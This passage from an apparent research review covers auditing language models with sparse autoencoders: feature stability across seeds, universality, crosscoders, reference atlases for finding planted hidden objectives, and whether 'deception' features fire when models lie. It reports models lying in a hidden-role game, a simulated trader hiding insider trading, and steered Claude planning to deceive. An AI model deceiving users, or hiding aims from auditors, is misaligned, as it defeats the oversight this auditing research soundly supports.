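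Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that we should expect this kind of instability. They found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days, colours, ages and temperatures along curves and surfaces, and that moving an activation gradually from the position for one day to the next smoothly changed the model's output. On this view, the model represents the whole curve, and its division into separate features comes from the SAE. Since many sets of directions can cover the same curve, different seeds may give different but equally valid descriptions.

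*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers some evidence that SAEs trained on GPT-2 can find different features within the same subspace. The researchers found the few hundred dimensions that best captured one SAE's unstable features, then measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within them. Those dimensions captured the second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the first's. The researchers also built an artificial dictionary in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Retrained SAEs found the 80 almost every time. They also kept finding the plane, but found any given one of the 20 features in it only about a quarter of the time.

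The artificial example shows that crowding features into a shared plane is enough to make them unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show this is the cause in GPT-2. The shared space in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable features effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or at least 450. A space that size would contain more than half the squared length of a typical random direction, so an auditor learns nothing about a particular concept from finding that the space recurs. For that, the auditor would need to find a much smaller group of features that recurs.

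### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs is impractical for a large model. Lim and colleagues therefore looked for properties of a single SAE that predict which of its features will reappear. They trained TopK SAEs on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, using three seeds, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The number of features active on each token, $k$, turned out to matter a great deal:

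| Active features per token | Features that fire regularly | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Most features in the last row had died in training, but even among those that ever fired, only about 16% were stable. Stability also fell as $k$ rose, both in Paulo and Belrose's work and in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

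The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When one stable and one unstable feature were compared, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time, and a combination of six statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded features to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for different choices of direction. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts to which every run devotes many features.

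The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, whereas the next most similar feature in the other run had a correlation of about zero. This is evidence against the possibility that crowding instead makes matches too easy, by giving a feature many similar directions nearby. It suggests that at least the stable features reappear as individual features, and not just as arbitrary directions in a shared space.

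An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which features need checking in a second run. The six-statistic version also worked on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after an adjustment for the scale of its activations. However, both Duan and Khan et al. linked crowding to steering that also affects other features, so a feature likely to reappear may also be harder to edit without changing others.

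### Does the matching feature do the same thing?

Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, because two features can add the same direction to different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into lists of numbers much as a language model does with text. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change from the original feature and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ the change from its match, the error is

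$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

Li tested 2,560 feature pairs in each of three set-ups. The pass rate was 12% in the middle of DINOv2, 41% near the end of SigLIP, and 70% near the end of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. In a control where the second SAE's directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any set-up passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features either, so a pass is good evidence that two features correspond.

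The usual threshold of 0.7 was too generous. In the middle of DINOv2, 512 pairs had both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and 208 of them failed. A cheaper calculation at the layer where the ablation happens helps explain this. Applying the error formula to what the two features add to each token there, instead of to the final output, gives

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their strengths across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's strengths divided by that of the original's. With equal sizes ($r = 1$), $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.18, so the pair passes. If the sizes are still equal and the directions are identical, but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the pair fails badly, though an auditor who compared only the directions would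 have called it a perfect match.

The formula also shows that a similarity of 0.7 is too low to pass at this layer. With the most favourable $r$, the error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$. When $c$ is 0.7, this is 0.51, twice the limit, even if the two features fire in perfect proportion. A pair needs a similarity of at least 0.87 to have any chance of passing.

This calculation only predicts the result of the full test, because later layers can magnify or cancel a difference. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each set-up. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and failed again on new images. But in the middle of DINOv2 the calculation added only 0.01 seconds per pair, while the full test took about a second, so an auditor could screen with the calculation and run the full test on the few features that matter.

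Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, in case one feature had split into several. This worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs in each set-up. The result seems to be evidence against the idea that unstable features are just different descriptions of a shared space, but it isn't decisive. In the days-of-the-week example, each feature fires on its own stretch of the circle, so a fixed combination of the other run's features would not reproduce one feature's ablation, even though removing the whole circle would have the same effect in either run. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on language models before an auditor could rely on its pass rates.

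### Can training make features stable?

Song and colleagues believe that consistency should be a standard requirement for SAEs. If features change between runs, researchers must label them again each time and cannot easily replicate one another's findings. They accept that single-run features are useful for exploration, but want researchers to define and measure an adequate level of stability before making claims about safety. Their best evidence that similarity matters comes from a language model's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how alike the labels of matched features were. Feature pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

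Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stable features. If an SAE reconstructs sufficiently varied data perfectly with exactly *k* features at a time, and no two combinations of *k* features give the same activation, its directions are unique apart from their order and scale. In a small artificial test that suited these assumptions, TopK features had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stable features in a language model.

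Other researchers have tried to change the training. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the argument that instability is to be expected, had earlier proposed archetypal SAEs with other colleagues. In this design, each direction must be a weighted average of typical activations, or stay close to one. The typical activations are the centres of clusters in the data. Fel and colleagues reported much more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung traced the improvement to the starting point. Every run had begun with the same cluster centres as its directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. They separated the two effects on a small Pythia model:

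| SAE | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Same cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The distance is one minus the average similarity of matched features, so lower is more stable. An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. When archetypal runs started from different random directions, they moved towards each other only about half as fast as ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung tested one language model layer and one class of images, and did not search for better settings, so the archetypal design may help elsewhere. They are still right that agreement between two runs is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed.

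An auditor can easily miss that two SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. A match between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than a match between SAEs with different seeds. Cosine similarity can also overstate a match when directions share a large common component. In Pythia, the cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.36 to one another, which fell to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation.

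Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler remedy, a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the penalty raised the share of live features with a strict match in other runs from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 features live in the SAE they used for steering. At those rates, the number of matched features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test whether an ordinary SAE of that size would do as well.

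### Would a stability filter discard what an auditor wants?

Ignoring every feature that fails to reappear in other runs would remove many artefacts, but it might also remove the features an auditor most needs. That risk is an inference from results about features in general, not a finding about features for deception or dangerous capabilities.

Dangerous behaviour may be rare in the text used to train an SAE, and rare features seem to be less stable across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Song and colleagues list better consistency for rare but potentially critical features as a problem for future work.

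But the link with rarity is weaker than these averages suggest. Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features that fired more often than shared ones. In Lim and colleagues' study, how often a feature fired was a poor guide to its stability. Firing frequency ranked a stable feature above an unstable one only 61% of the time in the smallest Pythia model and about half the time in GPT-2. However, they left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), so their result doesn't cover the rarest features.

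Deception may not be rare in an SAE's training text either. Novels and news reports are full of people lying, so the SAE has plenty of examples to learn a general feature from. Such a feature would also resemble GPT-2's stable features, many of which concern meaning, more than its unstable ones, many of which concern spelling. The argument is stronger for things that ordinary text seldom contains, such as a model's plan to hide its abilities from a test or the steps of an unusual cyberattack.

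For such concepts, a strict filter could discard features worth keeping. Suppose a feature for the concept appears in half of all runs, independently. An auditor who finds it in one SAE and keeps it only if it also appears in three more will keep it one time in eight. If the auditor instead searches all four SAEs and follows up anything relevant in any of them, the chance of finding the feature at least once is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The extra runs are therefore more useful for finding features than for filtering them, as long as the auditor has another way to weed out artefacts.

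Ablation can provide some of the evidence that a feature is grounded. If removing a direction reliably stops a model from giving false answers, that result still holds after the SAE is retrained, because the model and the direction haven't changed. But if the feature didn't reappear in the retrained SAE, that would weaken the claim that this direction is the model's own unit for deception. It would also weaken any reassurance from a single dictionary in which no deception feature fired, since another run might have had one that did.

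When a feature has no match in the second SAE, both runs may still have found the same part of the model's activity and divided it differently. One way to test this is to run the second SAE on the texts where the original feature fired and find the features that are unusually active there. The auditor could then remove the space those features span from the activations, do the same for a similar group from the first SAE, and compare the effects on the model's behaviour. Similar effects would suggest that both runs had found the same part. Removing a large enough space would change the output whatever the features stood for, so the comparison needs control groups of the same size, drawn from other features that fire about as often. These would show how much of the agreement comes from size alone.

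## Do other models have the same feature, and should an auditor require it?

Retraining an SAE on the same model tests whether a feature depends on the SAE. Researchers test whether it depends on the model by looking for a counterpart in a separately trained model, and they call a feature universal if it has counterparts in many models. Features for ordinary concepts often seem to be universal. But if somebody planted an aim in one model, we have no reason to expect a feature for it in others, so an auditor who kept only universal features could discard the most important one.

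### Do separately trained models converge?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. They then measured how closely each neuron's activity in one network tracked each neuron's activity in another across a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1, while the neurons that were hardest to match had no correlation much above 0.3 with any neuron in the other network. Some mismatches may only reflect how the networks spread the same information across neurons, for instance if one used six neurons for faces and another used five.

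In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized this, claiming that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image models of different designs, but called their evidence anecdotal. The claim also suggests a way to search for important features, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* adopts: "look for that which is universal".

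Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much broader claim. They argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure this, they listed the $k$ inputs most similar to each input $i$ according to each model, and calculated how much the two lists overlapped:

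$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more neighbours in common. When language models were given captions of the pictures shown to vision models, the better language models also overlapped more with the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. But the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or poor agreement.

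Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence between models came from how researchers measured it. Larger models have activations with more dimensions, and several common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers across two models and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

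Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which inputs were paired and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of a score above the shuffled level. Convergence on measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs were nearest neighbours remained, but not agreement about their distances.

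*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes measures of different things. The neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are related, while the overall measures also depend on distances or similarities. The paper introduces an overall measure that does not compare distances. It joins all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that both models share. This measure also showed convergence after the same correction. Convergence on both this measure and the neighbour measure weakened as distances were required to match more closely. Capable models therefore seem to agree increasingly about which inputs belong together, and much less about the exact geometry.

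These results provide little evidence about any single feature, because each score averages over whole activations and many inputs. If a feature fires on one input in 10,000, two models could differ completely on that feature without noticeably changing the score.

### Matching features between models

The cosine similarity that researchers use to match features across seeds doesn't work across models. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers and those in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even when two models are the same size, their coordinates have no particular relation to each other.

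In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features by when they fire. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose strength correlated most closely with it across tokens. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so they compared models that share a tokenizer, mostly from the same family.

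They then tested whether the paired features also had similar arrangements in the two models. One test, SVCCA, finds combinations of dimensions in each space along which the paired features line up, and averages the resulting correlations. It allows one space to be a rotated or stretched version of the other. A stricter test, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between every two features within each model and checks whether the distances rank in the same order in both.

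For a middle layer of each Gemma 2 model, SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and the stricter test gave 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the lower score fits the finding that distances between features match less closely across models than relations do. Groups of features for related words also matched. Between two Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. But country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39 compared with 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant.

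These scores describe the features that were easiest to match. The team removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. Some of the removed pairs may be good matches, so that figure doesn't estimate how many features are universal. Requiring a shared keyword also favours features for particular words over abstract ones. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would most likely never have fired. An auditor therefore can't use the experiment to judge whether rare features have counterparts.

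Another approach avoids matching by training one dictionary for several models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the models share one set of feature strengths, and each model has its own decoder that turns those strengths back into its activations. Feature 500, for example, is then the same feature in every model but has a different direction in each.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the activations of different models into a common format and passes them to a single SAE. The SAE has 32,768 features, 32 of which can fire at a time. For any two of the four models used in training, about 24 of the 32 features that fired on the same input were shared, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used in training. The conversion to a common format may produce some of this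 agreement, so a shared dictionary, though convenient for comparing models, is weaker evidence of universality than a match between two dictionaries trained separately.

### What a match is evidence for

Finding the same feature in separately trained models, using separately trained SAEs, is evidence that it isn't a quirk of one model's training or of one SAE. This evidence is most useful for general concepts. For example, if several models have a feature that fires on accounts of people lying, the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

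Different language models may instead share a feature because much of their training text comes from the same web pages. An SAE may then find the same pattern in all of them whether or not the models use it. Even two random networks with the same tokenizer could each have a feature, like the earlier one for "Stark", that fires on the same tokens. An auditor who relies on matches should therefore check how often features from random networks match too.

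Matching features by correlated firing can also pair features that stand for different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture in one model and a detector for dogs' bodies in another. The two would often fire together on ordinary photographs, but a fur coat would activate only the first. Similarly, a feature for fictional villains in one model might match a feature for deceit in another if most of the deceit in the test texts came from novels.

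Huh and colleagues' explanations for why models converge give some reason to hope that shared features are useful. If models converge because few representations can do many tasks well, then a feature appears in many models because it improves their performance. But features that models merely learned from similar training text would match as well, so a match alone can't show that a feature is useful. An auditor would have to ablate the feature in each model and see whether the outputs change in the same way. Olah and colleagues set a higher standard: researchers would also have to show that the same connections between features form in each model.

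The models must also be reasonably independent. A chat model shares most of what it learned with the base model it was built from, so a match between them is weak evidence of universality. Such a match resembles one between two SAEs that started from the same seed.

### Aims that only one model has

Auditors often look for something that sets one model apart. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model to recommend the developer's products whenever a user asks for financial advice. Other models will have features for finance, advertising and perhaps the developer's name, but none has been trained to connect them in this way. If the model has a dedicated feature for this aim, other models will have no counterpart. A universality requirement would then exclude the feature because it is unique to this model, which is also why an auditor would want to find it.

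The same applies to an aim that arises by accident in one model's training. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a special purpose may favour shortcuts that other systems don't share. A hidden aim is a special purpose of this kind.

An auditor can treat a counterpart in another model as support for a feature that represents a general concept such as lying. The lack of a counterpart is a reason to investigate, provided that the comparison would have found one if it existed. Work on crosscoders has shown that this condition is hard to meet.

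### Crosscoders and false differences

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models so that researchers can see what differs between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method as preliminary work at Anthropic. In the version that compares a base model with its chat version, each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ but two directions:

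$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

If the base direction has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and researchers took this to mean that the feature existed only in the chat model. Features unique to the chat model would be very useful to an auditor because they might show what the later training had added.

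Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the training penalty can produce a length of zero when the base model has the concept too. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

so every bit of length costs something. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the crosscoder reconstructs $c$ units of a contribution of $a$, it pays $(a-c)^2 + 2c$, which is lowest when $c = a - 1$. It therefore reconstructs 2 units for the chat model and none for the base model. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is present in the base model at a third of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

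In the other problem, latent decoupling, a concept common to both models can appear as two exclusive features. The penalty on a shared feature is its strength times the sum of its two lengths. If the crosscoder instead learns one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, and both fire on the same texts with the same strength, the total penalty is the same, so nothing in the loss favours the accurate description.

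To find these false differences, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio would be about one third. To tell the two problems apart, they also calculated separate ratios for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses.

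They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the penalty had found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can fire but does not penalise length. Under that limit, representing one concept with two features takes up an extra place. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed, including ones for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

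The better features also had more influence on behaviour. The researchers added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. Over full answers, though, the part of the activation that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. The crosscoder also doesn't distinguish a concept that the chat model has newly learned from an old one that now fires on different texts.

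*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models from different developers, reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. It reports that the features reserved for Qwen, a Chinese model, include one that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and that those reserved for Llama, from the American company Meta, include one for American exceptionalism. Such clear examples may be unusual, since Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire more often and on more unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

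### The reference feature atlas

A crosscoder compares a model with one other, and an auditor needs a new one for each pair. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one dictionary on four reference models and use it to examine a fifth. They call the shared dictionary an atlas. Its encoder reads the activations of all four reference models on the same text and produces one set of feature strengths:

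$$\mathbf{z} = E(\mathbf{h}_1, \mathbf{h}_2, \mathbf{h}_3, \mathbf{h}_4), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i = D_i\,\mathbf{z}$$

To attach the fifth model, the target, they leave the atlas as it is and fit only a linear decoder $D_*$, which predicts the target's activation from $\mathbf{z}$. What remains is

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_* - D_*\,\mathbf{z}$$

and they train a second, smaller dictionary on this residual. The atlas describes the target in terms of features that researchers have already labelled, while the second dictionary describes whatever the atlas failed to capture.

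The encoder never reads the target, so an atlas feature fires only in response to the reference models' activations. Wu and Che therefore want further evidence before an auditor attributes the feature to the target, such as the length of the feature's direction in the target's decoder or the effect of changing it.

The researchers built two atlases, each with 65,536 features, from five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. One atlas left out Mistral, which then served as its target, and the other left out Qwen. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned the tokens by character position.

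The atlases give some support to universality. Wu and Che took an atlas built without the target model, picked ten of its features associated with refusing harmful requests, and used them to steer the target. Mistral's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Features learned from other models can therefore control a new one, which correlated firing could not have shown. As with any steering, this doesn't prove that those directions normally determine whether the target refuses.

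### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che planted three objectives in copies of Mistral and Qwen to test whether the second dictionary could find something peculiar to the target. The objectives were to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand; to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, the ancient theory that planets move in circles upon circles; and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights.

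For each altered model, they fitted the decoder on neutral text, then collected answers that showed the objective, along with matched answers that didn't. They trained the second dictionary on the residuals from these answers and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the objective was present. They ran three seeds for each of the two targets, and each run covered all three objectives. In all six runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first.

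For Mistral, they compared this with an SAE trained on the altered model alone and with a crosscoder trained on the altered model and Llama:

| Method | Average rank of the best relevant feature | Training for each new model | Typical activity with the objective, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the target | 12 | 400 million tokens | 9.7 times |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 | 400 million tokens | 10.7 times |
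| Atlas and second dictionary | 1 | 52,622 tokens and 360 answers | 8.5 times |

Wu and Che count both alternatives as failures because neither put the objective first. But an auditor who reads the top 20 features would still have a good chance of finding it at rank 9 or 12 among thousands. In the last column, which covers the top six features from each method, the alternatives separated the two kinds of answer at least as sharply. The atlas mainly saved reading and computing time, and the training figure doesn't include building the atlas.

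The comparison also doesn't show that subtracting the atlas caused the improvement. The second dictionary learned from only a few hundred answers, many of them about the planted objective, whereas the other methods trained on 400 million tokens. A small dictionary trained on answers full of Lunaria Mousse may well have a prominent feature for it even without the subtraction. Training an ordinary SAE on the same answers, without subtracting the atlas, would show how much the subtraction contributed.

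The ranking also requires the auditor to know already which prompts bring out the objective, because it compares answers that show the objective with answers that don't. Anyone who read the first set would have noticed the dessert. The experiment shows that the method can locate a behaviour inside the model once an auditor has seen it. This is useful for explaining or suppressing the behaviour, but it is easier than discovering it.

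Wu and Che also tested whether the features affect what the model says. They combined the directions of the six top-ranked features and subtracted a multiple of the result at every step as the model wrote. On average across the objectives and targets, the share of answers expressing the objective fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Applying the edit only to the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64. The matched control answers never expressed the objective before or after the edit, so they don't show that it left other behaviour intact. Wu and Che note that the edited answers can become generic and treat the edit as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy.

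Small planted fine-tunes are also easier to detect than most hidden aims would be, because each objective had its own vocabulary and appeared in every relevant answer. An aim that emerged over long training might appear rarely, involve no distinctive words, and depend on small changes to many features that the reference models share. The atlas would then reconstruct most of it, leaving little for the second dictionary to capture.

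### A difference that nobody planted

The atlas without Qwen left 73% of the variance in the ordinary Qwen model's activations unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was one of the reference models. The second dictionary contained a group of features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments for putting public order above individual rights.

The researchers tested these features on political prompts that Qwen either always refused to engage with or always answered with a law-and-order framing. Suppressing the group reduced refusals to 64% and the law-and-order framing to 42%, with almost no change on 100 unrelated requests about subjects such as mathematics and recipes. This is evidence that the features affect Qwen's political answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found a similar difference by another method, so the difference is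 less likely to be an artifact of the atlas.

Unlike the planted objectives, this finding can't be checked against a known right answer. An automatic rubric scored the answers, and Qwen did not start from a neutral position on any of the prompts. Wu and Che stress that the result also depends on the choice of reference models. All four were Western, and if the panel had included another Chinese model, the atlas might have included the same features.

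A feature in the second dictionary may also be present in the reference models. The atlas left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, so it misses much of what they represent. A concept that it missed in all five models would end up in the target's residual and look peculiar to the target. This mistake is much like the false differences in crosscoders, and an auditor can check for it in a similar way, by testing whether the feature's firing also helps predict what the atlas missed in the reference models.

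The opposite mistake, overlooking a harmful tendency because all the reference models share it, is harder to notice. The atlas will include the tendency as normal and remove it from the residual. An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users, not just whether it does so differently from other models, therefore has to examine the shared features too.

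## Do features labelled "deception" track deception?

An auditor wants to know when the model itself deceives someone, but a feature labelled "deception" may fire reliably on stories about con artists and stay off while the model misleads a user. An auditor who searches for features with such labels will probably find several, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about liars.

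### The concept and the conduct

A model that accurately summarises a fraud trial has to represent deception, but it deceives nobody. A model that tells a user its code passed a test it never ran may be deceiving the user, though neither of them has mentioned lying. The topic of a text and the model's conduct can therefore vary separately:

| | Text about deception | Text about something else |
|---|---|---|
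| Model deceives | Bluffs in a game of hidden roles | Reports a test it never ran |
| Model is honest | Summarises a fraud trial | Gives a recipe |

A feature for the concept should fire in the left-hand column, and a feature for the conduct should fire in the top row. Both should fire on the bluff and stay off for the recipe, so an auditor who tests only those two cases can't tell which kind of feature it is. The fraud trial and the false test report can distinguish them. A model might also apply its general concept of deception to its own behaviour, in which case one feature would fire on every case except the recipe. That feature would still be useful, but someone would have to check whether the model was deceiving or only reading about deception each time it fired.

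Whether a report is deceptive also depends on what the model represents as true. If the model wrongly represents the test as having run, its report is a mistake, and a deception feature should not activate.

Templeton and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that knowing about lies differs from telling them. For example, the feature they labelled "biding time" fired on characters who wait years for revenge, and the one for "treacherous turns" fired on a bait-and-switch in a company takeover. The SAE's training text contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. The SAE therefore had few chances to learn what Claude's activations look like when Claude misleads a user, though it had many to learn about other people's betrayals.

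Templeton and colleagues did change Claude's behavior by steering features. Setting a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation made Claude plan, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user. They also asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. Setting this feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget things. A high setting of a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The feature they noticed during an actual falsehood was labelled as being about dilemmas, not lying. But this was one prompt, and they stated that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety.

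### Lies in a game of hidden roles

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labelled features on lies that models generated. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a written history of five rounds and the role of Fascist Leader, and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, two players demand to know which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and an elected president can pardon the offence. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, so it has a reason to lie and claim to be a Liberal.

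All 38 models lied at least once. The team ran 2 to 30 trials per model, so the rates for individual models are rough. Grok 3 lied least often, in 2 of 10 trials.

The team then searched the feature labels in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate on most of the lies. They also mostly failed to activate on a selection of transcripts from earlier work, in which a simulated stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

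That is input-side evidence of poor sensitivity, though DeLeeuw and colleagues give no counts. Some of the features, such as one for misinformation in the news, would not be expected to fire on a party game. But a feature for the concept of deception should have fired while the model read the game's instructions, which introduce it as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discuss at length whether anyone will punish a lie. The paper does not report activations on the instructions and on the model's speech separately. If the features were off throughout, they failed to detect even the concept. If they fired on the instructions but not during the speech, they may have tracked the concept correctly and missed the model's deceptive conduct.

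The study tests the labels better than it tests the dictionary. The search would have missed a feature that fired on every lie if its label described something else, and it could also have missed a narrower feature that had absorbed the general one. The secrecy feature also needs a further check, because the team does not report whether it fired when a model admitted its role. The feature may respond to any speech in a game of hidden roles.

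### Steering did not stop the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the steering experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, using an online tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the political parties with Snails and Slugs, in case the model's political leanings affected the results. The tool's scale runs from −1, which suppresses a feature, to +1, which turns it up fully. They tried more than 100 hand-picked features, including ones for lying, scheming and identity.

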